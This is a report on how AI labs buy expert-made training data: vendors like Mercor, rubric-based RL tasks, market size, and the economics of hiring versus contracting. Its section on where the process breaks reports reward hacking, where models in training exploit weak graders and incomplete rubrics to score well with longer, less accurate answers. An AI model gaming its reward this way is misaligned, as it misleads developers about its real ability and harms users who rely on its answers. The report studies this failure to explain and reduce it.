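# Why AI companies use contractors and employed experts to produce training data, and what it means for the workers

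## What human-made training data are and who produces them

Human-made training data are examples, judgments and tests that people write so that an artificial intelligence (AI) model can learn from them. The companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, are called labs. They buy large amounts of these data and produce some themselves. Since about 2024 they have increasingly sought people with a profession or an advanced degree, such as lawyers, doctors, bankers, engineers and scientists. Most of these experts are independent contractors who work through an outside firm, and a smaller number are employees.

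Nearly everything a language model learns from originally came from people, but only some of it was made for training models. A lab first trains a model only to predict the next word or piece of a word in a vast body of text, much of it web pages written for other people to read. The resulting model can continue a document, but it makes a poor assistant because it invents facts and often ignores what the user asked for. In the next stage, called post-training, the lab trains the model further to make it useful and reliable. Most of the work that labs buy from experts goes into this stage.

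### The four products

A demonstration is an example of a task done well, which the lab trains the model to imitate. For example, a doctor might write the answer she would give a patient who asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with a blood thinner.

A preference comparison is a person's judgment of which of two or more model answers is better. For instance, a lawyer reads two summaries of the same lease and picks the one that mentions the tenant's right to leave early.

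A rubric is a checklist that an expert writes for scoring answers. For a question about chest pain, a cardiologist might give points for asking how long the pain has lasted and take points away for advice to wait until morning. A program or a second model can then use the rubric to score a great many of the model's answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

The fourth product is the task together with its environment for reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by scoring its attempts. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at labs and startups for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, define a task as a prompt that sets a goal, plus a grader, which is the program or model that scores each attempt. They define the environment as the actions open to the model and everything those actions affect, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program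 with a company's sales figures in it. Brendan Foody, the chief executive of the data firm Mercor, described a legal example in a Sequoia Capital talk, *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. Lawyers from firms such as Latham & Watkins write up a matter from their own practice, outline the related emails and files, and set questions such as how large two oil companies' liabilities could be under an oil statute. Models fill in much of the detail from that outline, and the lawyers also write the rubric for grading the answers. Foody said some of Mercor's tasks would take a person a few hours and some up to a month.

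These products overlap in practice. A rubric is often the grader inside a task, and Barber and Denain found that people in the industry disagree on where a task ends and an environment begins. The same material can also be used to test a model rather than train it. Testing is the less common use, at least for environments. An employee of one startup told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumbered requests for tests by ten or twenty to one.

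### Who pays whom, and who directs the work

Labs usually get experts' work through a data vendor, a firm that recruits people and sells their work as training data. Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI, Handshake and Turing are among the best known. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), such vendors usually hire white-collar professionals as contractors. In this report, a professional hired this way is a contract expert.

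Mercor, a training-data vendor, bills labs and other clients and separately pays independent contractors in dozens of countries, according to *When you go from $2 million a month* (Brazeal and Shimozawa, 2026), a post on its engineering blog. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) calls this kind of purchase commissioning and distinguishes it from licensing. A lab that commissions data pays for material that does not exist yet, whereas OpenAI was licensing a publisher's existing material when it agreed to pay News Corp more than $250 million over five years. The price of commissioned data typically starts from the expert's hourly rate, and the vendor adds a charge for coordination, curation and quality control.

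It is harder to say who directs the work. Usually the lab decides what kind of data it wants, and the vendor finds the people, instructs them and checks their work. The workers can know very little about the project. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (roughly, "Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, describes Katya (a pseudonym), a former journalist and marketing writer who joined several hundred people on a Mercor project. They wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, then an ideal answer to each, then a long list of what made the answer ideal. Each item took hours, and other workers then reviewed the results. The managers spoke only of "the client", and nobody told Katya whose model she was helping to train or what the project was for.

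Two arrangements that Foody described in his talk depart from this pattern. Mercor builds some datasets at its own expense and sells them to several customers, so no single lab directs the experts who make them. It also sometimes supplies people by the hour, and the customer organizes their work. Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, began as this kind of client. A contract expert may therefore take instructions from either the vendor or the vendor's customer.

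Staff experts, who stand outside this chain, are people with professional or academic training whom a lab or vendor employs to produce training data or direct its production. A lab pays its staff experts a salary and directs them itself, without a vendor. Barber and Denain point to job postings by xAI and Anthropic for teams that build environments, and one founder told them there had been "substantially more in-housing" recently. Vendors have employees too, but few compared with their contractors. The research firm Sacra counts more than 400 full-time employees at Mercor, where a single project can take on 5,000 contractors or more. Many of those employees are presumably engineers and salespeople rather than staff experts.

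### From general labelling to professional work

For most of its history, this work required no professional qualifications. According to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that opened about 2005, let businesses hire people for small tasks that computers could not do, at a few cents per task. Its workers were generalists, hired for ordinary literacy and judgment rather than for a degree.

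Generalists also produced the training data for the first chatbots, though they were more carefully chosen. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors for OpenAI based on a screening test. The contractors wrote demonstrations, and the researchers trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, to imitate them. The contractors then ranked the model's answers from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answer a person would prefer, and used its predictions as the score in reinforcement learning. The datasets were small by current standards, with about 13,000 prompts for the demonstrations and 33,000 for the rankings. Much of the material was everyday writing. One illustrative prompt asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career, and any careful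 reader can judge the answers.

People preferred the answers of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The judges included the contractors whose taste had shaped the model, so Ouyang and colleagues checked the result with a second group who had produced none of the training data. That group preferred the new models at about the same rate. A modest amount of human judgment had improved answers for users more than a hundredfold increase in size did, which largely explains why labs kept buying it. Scale AI, Surge AI and others later employed thousands of people to write and score answers in the same way for ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022.

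According to 凤凰网, models trained this way became good at sounding clever but remained too unreliable for much professional work. Software was the exception because a computer can check whether code runs, so a model can improve at coding by trial and error. No such automatic check exists for financial analysis or advertising copy. Labs responded by paying professionals to write rubrics, which describe in detail what counts as good work in their field. This is how rubrics became a product that labs buy in bulk.

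Foody says the shift from crowds of generalists to lawyers, doctors and bankers came as 2024 approached. He sells these professionals' services, which is a reason to discount his account a little, but the vendors' histories support it. Three nineteen-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 as a recruiting site that matched technology companies with engineers abroad. They changed the business because AI developers kept asking for professionals who could produce training data. Handshake spent most of its twelve years as a job site for college graduates and entered AI training only in 2025. Pay changed too. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that by October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys. Amazon had permanently closed Mechanical Turk on September 30, three weeks before that report.

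General work much like that of OpenAI's 40 contractors still exists. After the client cancelled Katya's first project, Mercor offered her a second, rating conversations between a chatbot and its users, many of whom seemed to be practising their English. She judged whether the chatbot had followed instructions and whether its tone was right.

### The size of the trade

Most of the available figures concern Mercor, and they use two accounting terms, gross revenue and annualized revenue. Gross revenue is everything customers pay the vendor, which passes most of it on to the contractors. Sacra puts the contractors' share at 60 to 70% for Mercor and notes that gross revenue therefore measures what customers spend, not what the company keeps. Annualized revenue is a projection of what the vendor would take in over a full year at the pace of a recent short period, often a month.

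Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents that The Information, a technology news site, saw that July. On Sacra's percentages, contractors received between $370 million and $430 million, which left Mercor roughly $185 million to $245 million for its own costs and any profit. Two years earlier, its gross revenue had been $10 million, according to Hornstein in *Venture's AI Fever Goes Nuclear*. About 91% of its 2026 revenue came from makers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that labs train, so the trade still depends on a few buyers. At the Sequoia Capital event that summer, Foody's host put the company's annualized revenue at about $2 billion, double what it had been about four months before.

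Brazeal and Shimozawa wrote in May 2026 that Mercor was paying more than $2 million a day to over 30,000 contractors active each week. By August, it was paying more than $4 million a day to 30,000 contractors, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article published under that title by The Star in Malaysia. Both sets of figures come from Mercor. The later payment figure is at least plausible, since it comes to about $1.5 billion a year, roughly what contractors would receive if Mercor's annualized revenue had risen a little above $2 billion. Oddly, payments doubled while the reported number of contractors stayed about the same, but 30,000 may be a round number that nobody had updated.

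Foody gave a figure of 2.5 million expert hours for the second quarter of 2026. Spread over 30,000 people and thirteen weeks, that is between six and seven hours a week each, or the work of about 4,800 people on a forty-hour week. Some contractors surely work full time while a project lasts, but for the typical contract expert this looks like a side job. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) describes more than five million experts in Mercor's network "getting paid to train frontier AI models". If the weekly count is still anywhere near 30,000, fewer than one in a hundred of them work in a given week. Foody wrote that post to mark a new investment of $750 million, which valued Mercor at $20 billion. Later in November, The Information reported in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that the company planned to open an office in Asia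 and was seeking Chinese model developers as customers.

Handshake has grown even faster, from a lower base. Two people familiar with its finances told The Information that its gross annualized revenue from AI training reached nearly $1 billion in 2026. It had been $550 million in January and between $5 million and $10 million a year before the report.

The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. The money would pay for software engineering as well as experts' time. Barber and Denain, who cite the report, compare it with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was on course to spend on computing power for research and development in 2026, about twice the figure for 2025. (This is separate from the $19 billion that OpenAI spent on all research and development in 2025, according to The Energy Mag's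 *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026).) The comparison is rough because Anthropic is the smaller company, but the gap is still wide. Mercor's and Handshake's combined annualized revenues, from all their customers, are about $3 billion, less than a sixth of what OpenAI expected to spend on computing for research and development.

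## How an expert's work becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning can improve a model at a kind of work only if there is some way to tell good attempts from bad ones. A computer can often do this for mathematics and code, and some office work is nearly as easy to check. In *Echoverse*, Pandya, Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft Research built working copies of banking, booking and forum sites. They graded a model's attempts against the sites' own databases, checking, for example, whether a booking had the right dates and number of guests.

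A legal memo can't be checked against a database. Two good memos on the same contract may have almost no sentences in common, and a bad one can be fluent and well organized but wrong about the clause that matters most. Simple automatic tests do not help much. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas et al., 2026) describes a popular test of instruction following that a model can pass by writing gibberish with no commas and no letter "c".

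In his Sequoia Capital talk, Foody argued against asking a model to define good work instead, because a model cannot reliably find its own mistakes. He said that if it wrote the criteria for work it does badly, perhaps half of them would be right, which he considers too noisy for training. Foody has a commercial interest in this view because he sells the alternative. But Mehta and colleagues, who work for the data vendor Surge AI, cite a comparison by another group in which the same grader was about 27 percentage points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with model-written ones.

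### One task from request to update

Suppose a lab finds that its model reviews contracts badly, so the lab orders several hundred contract-review tasks from a vendor. The task below is invented, but its steps follow the procedures that vendors describe.

A commercial lawyer begins by writing the prompt. Her client, a small hospital group, is about to sign a software contract, and its finance director wants a one-page memo on what to change first. The lawyer attaches the source files, which are the forty-page contract, a fee schedule and some emails. Then she writes her own version of the memo as a reference answer and reads several answers from current models to see how they go wrong.

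The next step is to write the rubric. Mehta and colleagues explain that at Surge AI, the rubric's author first restates in her own words what the user wants and why. In their example, a person summarizes a Spanish economics article in fluent Spanish and asks for help improving. If the author read that request too literally, her rubric would give points for lists of beginner's vocabulary. The lawyer's rubric has five criteria, and the last has a negative weight because it describes a fault.

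| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the supplier's liability stops at three months' fees | 6 | Yes: 6 | No: 0 |
| States that the contract renews for two years unless the client cancels 90 days ahead | 5 | No: 0 | Yes: 5 |
| Offers replacement wording for the liability clause | 4 | Yes: 4 | No: 0 |
| Fits on one page | 2 | Yes: 2 | Yes: 2 |
| Cites a clause that does not exist | −3 | No: 3 | Yes: 0 |
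| Points out of 20 | | 15 | 7 |

The scoring follows a formula from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. An answer earns the weight of every desirable criterion it meets and of every fault it avoids. The program then divides the total by the sum of all the weights, ignoring minus signs:

score = (weights of desirable criteria met + weights of faults avoided) ÷ (sum of all weights)

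Answer A scores 15/20, or 0.75, and answer B scores 7/20, or 0.35.

Since a model will do the grading, the lawyer also has to test whether it applies her criteria as she would. At Surge AI, the person who writes the criteria grades an answer by hand and checks that the model reaches the same verdict. She then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the model's verdict changes too. One writer had asked for a poem without alliteration, and the model counted "his heart" as a violation, so the writer had to specify that only repeated stressed sounds counted.

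A second expert reviews the whole task independently, and a senior reviewer settles any disagreement. Some vendors also have another expert do the task without seeing the reference answer. Then the vendor runs a current model on the task. Mercor typically collects ten attempts, and software and human reviewers check that the scores match the quality of the work. The vendor delivers the prompt, files and rubric to the lab only after these checks.

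The lab's model now attempts the task several times, eight in the experiments of Pandya and colleagues and sixteen in one that Mehta and colleagues describe. In a common method, the training program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make the text of above-average attempts slightly more likely and the text of below-average attempts slightly less likely. If A and B were the only attempts, the average would be 0.55, so A would get +0.20 and B −0.20. The lawyer's judgment affects the model only through these numbers. Over many such tasks, answers that deal with liability caps score higher and become more common, even though nobody tells the model that the caps matter.

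### Why the tasks have to keep getting harder

If the model always passes a task or always fails it, every attempt gets the same score. Each score then equals the average, so the differences are all zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

Buyers therefore want tasks that the current model can do only some of the time. In January 2026 Barber and Denain reported that several of their 18 interviewees wanted the model to pass at least 2 to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A lab might drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Foody prefers tasks that the model fails on a single try but gets right once or twice in sixteen. Pandya and colleagues ran the model on each task four times and kept only the tasks it solved one to three times.

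The floor makes sense only for a lab that can run many attempts at each task. At a 2% pass rate, eight attempts have about a 15% chance of including a success, while 64 attempts have about a 73% chance. Eight attempts at a task with a 70% pass rate nearly always include both passes and failures, so the ceiling must have another reason. Presumably the model still learns from such tasks, but the lab would rather use the computing power on harder ones.

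A pass rate of zero can mean that the task is impossible, or that it is too hard for now and can become useful later in training. The blind solution helps distinguish these cases, since a task that another expert has completed is at least feasible.

Rubrics reduce the problem because they give partial credit. An answer that meets 28 of 30 criteria scores well above one that meets 15, even though neither fully passes. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes a document-retrieval experiment in which, when scoring seldom gave any credit, only about 6.5% of the groups of attempts contained a useful difference in scores. Giving credit more often fixed that, but only the version with a rubric drawn from experts' knowledge improved the retrieval itself.

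As the model improves, it starts to pass every time on tasks it used to pass only sometimes, and somebody has to write harder ones. That person must be able to recognize a right answer where the model usually gives a wrong one. Any careful reader could judge GPT-3's suggestions for reviving a career, but the contract task needs a lawyer. Once models reliably find the liability cap, a harder version will need a lawyer who can see how the cap interacts with an indemnity buried in a schedule. Mechanize, a company that builds software engineering tasks for labs, finds that new engineers' most common mistake is underestimating current models. It advises them to take their first idea and make it ten times harder. Foody expects to need tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours, whereas agents today mostly train on tasks that would take under ten.

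Harder tasks require more expertise, but not always a higher degree. The training tasks of Mehta and colleagues are largely business writing and scheduling, and much of their difficulty comes from the number of requirements, with a median of 19 criteria per task. A model that met each of 19 criteria 95% of the time, independently, would meet all of them only 38% of the time. On their benchmark in June 2026, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fully passed 40.4% of tasks. Part of the required expertise is experience with models. One researcher told Barber and Denain that a very heavy user of a coding agent may be better at finding its limits than an AI researcher is.

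### GDPval as a documented example

Vendors rarely publish how they made a particular dataset. The best public account of experts writing tasks at scale is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which describes a test rather than training data. The team built 1,320 tasks at OpenAI from the work of people in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, engineers and financial analysts. They thanked unnamed "vendor partners" for their help.

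OpenAI required at least four years of experience in the occupation, and its experts averaged 14. Applicants went through a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and fewer than one in ten were allowed to contribute tasks. Each expert turned a piece of real work into a request, usually with reference files, and supplied the finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Each task would take an expert about seven hours on average.

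A model first screened each submission for obvious faults, such as a missing file or a task that looked as if it would take only five minutes. A generalist then checked the submission against the project's rules, and someone from the same occupation judged whether the task was realistic and feasible. A third reviewer worked with the author until the task was good enough. Every task had at least three human reviews, and the average was five.

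GDPval's main scores come from rankings by other members of the occupation, not from rubrics. These graders saw the request and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, at least one of them made by a human, and ranked them. The work was not always anonymous, since Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Patwardhan and colleagues had 220 of the tasks graded this way, with nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 per model. An average comparison took over an hour, so grading a single model took about a year of one person's full-time work. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models tested, equalling or beating the human's work in 47.6% of comparisons.

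That cost makes automatic grading appealing. OpenAI trained a grader to imitate the experts, and it agreed with them 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The five-point gap matters more than it seems to, because two people picking winners at random would agree half the time. The grader, which used GPT-5, also agreed with the experts less often on answers from OpenAI's stronger models.

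GDPval leaves out conversations with colleagues and clients, as well as tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge, which a practitioner can use but cannot fully write down. Its prompts spell out nearly everything. When the researchers cut them to less than half their length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. So even a careful process with experienced people captures only the part of a job that fits into a written brief.

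### What training on rubrics has achieved

Companies that sell training tasks report large gains from small numbers of them. Mehta and colleagues trained a small open model on about 900 tasks, which raised the share of criteria it met on tasks it had not seen from 57.9% to 73.4%. That matched the score of a model about sixty times its size that had not been trained on the tasks. The small model also gained 8.4 and 10.1 points on two tests written by other groups. These results all come from a single training run. Foody said that training on 1,800 of Mercor's tasks raised a model's score in corporate law from 4.7% to 26.6%.

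The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives a more useful breakdown because it measures each stage of training separately for a medical model from November 2026. Training the model to imitate example answers added 7.6 points on the hard version of HealthBench, a test for which physicians wrote the criteria. Reinforcement learning with fixed rubrics then added 12.5 points, and a later stage with rubrics that changed during training added 3.1. The total rose from 23.0 to 46.0. The fixed-rubric stage also produced the largest gain on HealthBench's professional version, 12.2 points. These results are good evidence that rubrics work as a training method, but they don't show how much of the gain depends on having experts write the rubrics, and HealthBench itself grades answers with rubrics.

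Smaller experiments have gone less well. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on about 320 prompts, and the model's average rubric score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 before starting to fall. The improvement on a separate test was too small to distinguish from chance. The model improved most in style, phrasing and format, and it still failed some criteria about content and facts.

### Where the process breaks

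A model in training learns to produce whatever scores well, even when that isn't what the expert intended. This is called reward hacking, and its simplest form exploits a weak grader. Mahmoud and colleagues, at the vendor Scale AI, trained a model on medical questions with a weak grader and compared the grader's judgments with those of three leading models. Early in training, all three rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak grader had newly marked as met. By the end, they rejected 65%. In a typical mistake, the weak grader marked a criterion as met when the answer did only one of the two things required. With a better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

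A better grader does not fix an incomplete rubric. Even with the strong grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained medical model on 85.8% of prompts, while the same judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were longer and contained more false statements. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted material. A program generated those rubrics, but the physicians' criteria in HealthBench also favor inclusion, by 76% to 22.5%.

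The contract rubric has this weakness too. An answer that summarized every clause would mention both the liability cap and the renewal term, and it would invent nothing. It would earn 14 points out of 20, almost as many as answer A, even though it would run far over a page, offer no new wording, and fail to tell the finance director what to change first.

Medicine seems especially exposed. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), rubric training lowered a measure of how appropriate the answers were by 28.9 points in medicine and 11.2 in science, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Naming an item on a medical checklist without analysing it earned about a third as much as adding real substance. Scale AI's *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests a partial remedy, which is to hide a random part of each rubric at every training step. Hiding 30 to 50% worked best. The method raised scores from a stronger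 judge by up to 3% on a medical test and 7% on a research test, which is not nearly enough to remove the problem.

Graders can also fail good work. Mechanize describes a test that looked for a parameter name the model had no way of knowing. In *Echoverse*, a broken guest-count control prevented correct bookings from registering, and repairs to the forum site raised the number solved in one group of 37 tasks from zero to 36. Without those repairs, the failures would have looked like a weakness in the model. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), a paper on a medical model, reports discarding 11.6% of its automatically written rubric items after checking them against the case reports.

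Experts also disagree, and a rubric's score hides their disagreement. In the contract example, a memo that did everything else right but cited a nonexistent clause would score 17 out of 20, more than answer A. Some lawyers would accept that score, while others would disqualify the memo for the invented clause. GDPval had new experts rate the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, and about 23% of the new ratings favoured GPT-5. A senior reviewer can settle such disputes, but the model then learns that reviewer's opinion rather than a consensus of the profession.

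Training on expert work also assumes that an expert did the work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI to do it. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026), the projects' rules prohibit ChatGPT, the writing aid Grammarly and even AI detectors. Attitudes to AI use vary between companies. Foody thinks Mercor's experts should use chatbots to fill in emails and files, and engineers at Mechanize direct coding agents for most of the day. AI use becomes a problem when a model supplies the judgment, because the lab is then paying for an opinion it could have got directly from a model.

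Sometimes the person doing the work is not the one the platform vetted. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a messaging group in which a man with a Kenyan phone number offered verified accounts on the AI training platform Outlier that were registered in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. Checking identity and qualifications at sign-up does not stop someone else from taking over the account later.

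Hiring more people does not solve any of this. A founder told Barber and Denain that "finding the experts isn't that hard" and that the hard part was managing them and controlling quality. At Mechanize, one engineer spends about a week on a task, mostly repairing the grader. Mercor works on a much larger scale. Foody said that a single lab might buy 50,000 tasks a month, or 150,000 a quarter. Even if all 2.5 million expert hours he reported for the second quarter had gone to one such order, each task would have had less than 17 hours for writing, review and testing. That may be enough for a short task, but hardly for one that takes a person weeks. Reviewers are also harder to add than task writers. OpenAI's researchers began GDPval by reading every task themselves, and they promoted reviewers mostly from the experts whose tasks were consistently good. A vendor that doubles its contractors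 immediately has twice as much work to check, but needs time to learn which of the new contractors can review.

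## Why labs use contract firms for some work and employees for other work

A lab that needs several thousand reviewed tasks can order them from a vendor or hire people to make them. Economists call this a make-or-buy decision, and firms also face it with services such as legal advice and cleaning. Most large labs buy some of their expert work and hire people to do the rest.

### What economic theory predicts

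In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the British economist Ronald Coase asked why firms employ anybody when they could buy each piece of work on the market. He answered that buying has costs besides the price. The buyer has to find a seller, learn what the work ought to cost and negotiate a contract for each job. An employment contract replaces many of those negotiations with one. The employee accepts a wage and agrees to follow the employer's directions within certain limits, so the employer doesn't have to specify every task in advance. Managing employees has costs too, and Coase expected a firm to grow until doing one more job inside cost as much as buying it outside.

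Oliver Williamson, an American economist who developed Coase's idea from the 1970s on, tried to work out which jobs firms would keep inside. He looked at how often a firm needs the work, how uncertain the work is, and how much it depends on investments that are worth little elsewhere. Suppose a lab picks one of a hundred suitable chemists, and she spends six months learning how its models go wrong when they plan a synthesis. She is now more useful to the lab than any of the others, but much of what she has learned would be of little use to another employer. Each side can therefore press the other for better terms, and no contract can cover every dispute. Williamson thought firms tend to bring such work in-house, where a manager can settle disputes as they come up.

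How often a lab needs experts to produce training data varies widely by field. A lab can use software engineers every week of the year, but it might need a marine insurance specialist for only ten days. The quality of the data is also hard to specify in advance. Even if a contract requires 500 legal tasks with 20 criteria each, it can't easily ensure that those criteria are the important ones.

Two kinds of knowledge give labs a reason to employ people rather than use contract firms. The first is what a worker, such as a chemist, learns about one lab's models, which has little value elsewhere. The second is the lab's secrets, which are valuable because rivals would want them. A list of commissioned tasks can show what a model does badly and what the lab hopes to sell next. A contract can forbid a vendor to pass that on, but the lab may never find out whether somebody did.

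### Fifty biologists by tomorrow

The strongest reason to use a vendor is that labs need many kinds of expert, each for a short time. In Fast Company Middle East's *How human expertise is quietly powering AI*, Matt Fitzpatrick, chief executive of the data vendor Invisible Technologies, describes most of his firm's work as "hyper-specific experts for short sprints at a time". A client might ask for 50 experts in computational biology overnight and expect usable data within a week. He calls this "a complicated thing to do in house".

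He has a business interest in saying this, because labs that did the work themselves would not need him, but the arithmetic supports his claim. Fifty people working 40 hours each supply 2,000 hours in a week, a little more than one full-time employee works in a year. One employee would deliver the data about a year late. Fifty new employees would deliver it on time, but the lab might have no work for them the following week.

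Vendors can also find people faster because they search for many customers at once. A founder interviewed by Barber and Denain said the vendors' main advantage was that "they have the guys". Mercor uses an AI interviewer to interview applicants by video. It reuses the results, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, so a physician who has passed a test of diagnostic reasoning does not have to retake it for the next project. By February 2025, Mercor had evaluated 468,000 applicants. Filling a job ordinarily takes about 63 days, according to Contrary Research, and by then an AI lab may have moved on to another version of its model.

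Many of these experts would not take a permanent job. Fast Company Middle East reports that many work full time in their own fields. A practising emergency physician may be able to work for a lab only a few evenings a week, and if she left medicine to join it, her knowledge of current practice would slowly go out of date.

Buying data also commits the lab to little. The lab can let a contract lapse if it is unhappy with a dataset, and it avoids the benefits and other obligations that come with employees. In The Information, Stephanie Palazzolo reports that individual researchers and teams at some labs make their own deals with data startups, worth hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. OpenAI, by contrast, buys through a central data team. A researcher with a budget can presumably arrange a small order much more easily than a new permanent position.

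Labs can also benefit from competition between suppliers. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) count more than 35 companies selling RL environments, most with fewer than 20 employees and only one to three customers. They believe Anthropic buys from more than a dozen such firms and is often a new firm's first customer. They think it wants enough suppliers to make environments a standard product and bring prices down. Investors who fund the startups then help pay for Anthropic's data.

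Competition among vendors also reduces labs' need to define quality in advance, because they can measure it afterwards. Fitzpatrick says that AI companies often order similar data from several vendors and compare the results. 虎嗅网, a Chinese business news site, reported in November 2026 that model companies had begun to calculate the return on the data they buy. They train a model with and without a batch of data to see what difference it makes, a test called an ablation, and they have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be a mess. But a lab gets the result only after paying for the data and the computing power, and a disappointing result for a batch of 1,000 tasks does not show which tasks were bad.

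Managing suppliers takes work, and each vendor a lab adds creates more of it. Kourabi and Patel think this is why Anthropic requires vendors to build on particular software frameworks and has set up a platform for dealing with them. This work is among the costs of using the market that Coase described.

### What a lab gains by employing people

Barber and Denain list three reasons that labs produce data in-house: they avoid the vendor's margin, keep their training priorities confidential, and already have the experts in some fields, most obviously AI research. A lab's own researchers know that subject better than almost anyone a vendor could find, and they are there every week. Tasks based on their work could also reveal the lab's most valuable secrets. According to every part of the theory, labs should produce these tasks in-house.

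Labs also pay more for data that no competitor has. Two founders of environment companies independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs roughly four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. That multiple would make sense if a vendor could otherwise sell the same task to four or five labs, because an exclusive buyer has to make up for the lost sales.

Suppose a task costs $1,000 to make, whether a lab or a vendor makes it. A vendor that sells it to five labs can earn $500 by charging each of them $300, a price no in-house team can match. If one lab wants the task to itself, the vendor will ask for $1,200 to $1,500, so the lab would save money by making it in-house. This invented example shows why a lab might buy ordinary data that its rivals also have and make the data it hopes will set its model apart.

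Labs do not always follow this rule. Kourabi and Patel report that most of the environment companies they name sell under exclusive contracts. The labs that buy from them either value speed enough to pay the premium or could not make the same environments at close to the vendor's cost.

Employment also keeps people on the same problem for longer. A staff expert can watch the model change from month to month, talk to the researchers who train it and find out which of her tasks improved it. A contractor, like Katya, may not even know whose model it is. Some labs get part of this benefit without employing the people who do the work. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI has contractors work on an internal platform called Feather, which lets it control the tools and see the work as they do it.

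It is unclear how far labs have moved toward employing people to produce data. Barber and Denain's report of "substantially more in-housing" rests on one founder's remark, although Kourabi and Patel also say OpenAI is building an in-house team to reduce its reliance on Surge, Mercor and Handshake. Both accounts date from January 2026. Over the next six months, Mercor took in more revenue than in all of 2025, nearly all of it from model developers. Any increase in the data labs made themselves was therefore in addition to what they bought.

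### When an employee is cheaper

How much a lab saves by avoiding a vendor's margin depends on how busy it can keep an employee. Let *S* be the employee's annual cost, including benefits, and *H* the hours she is available to work each year. A contractor earns *w* per hour and the vendor adds a markup *m*, so the lab pays (1 + *m*)*w* per hour. Let *k* be the number of contractor hours that one employee hour replaces. It is above 1 if, for example, she needs less instruction than a contractor or reviewers reject less of her work.

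If the lab has useful work for a share *u* of her hours, she does as much as *u* × *H* × *k* contractor hours. Employing her is cheaper when buying those hours would cost more than *S*, which means when

*u* > *S* ÷ (*H* × (1 + *m*) × *w* × *k*)

Suppose an employee costs $300,000 a year for 1,800 hours, and a contractor earns $100 an hour, to which the contract firm adds a 40% markup. The same number of contractor hours would cost the lab 1,800 × $140, or $252,000. If the two work equally well (*k* = 1), the threshold is 300,000 ÷ 252,000, or 1.19. The lab can't use 119% of the employee's hours, so the contractor is always cheaper. If each of her hours replaces two contractor hours (*k* = 2), the threshold falls to 0.60, and she is cheaper if the lab uses more than 60% of her hours.

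On these figures, avoiding the vendor's margin does not by itself justify hiring an employee. She must also be at least 1.19 times as productive as a contractor if she is always busy, and about 1.5 times as productive if she has useful work 80% of the time.

The illustrative 40% markup is close to Mercor's. Contrary Research cites a report that Mercor's markup was about 35% in February 2024. Later figures are for gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay. Mercor's was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (roughly, "The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic"), which summarizes reporting by The Information. If pay is the only direct cost, those margins correspond to markups of 37% and 49%. Mercor expects its margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. The table shows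 how busy an employee would have to be at each markup, with the other illustrative figures unchanged.

| Vendor's markup | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.5 | *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (illustration) | 119% | 79% | 60% |
| 49% (Mercor, second quarter of 2026) | 112% | 74% | 56% |
| 85% (Mercor's forecast for 2027) | 90% | 60% | 45% |
| 127% (Mercor's forecast for 2030) | 73% | 49% | 37% |

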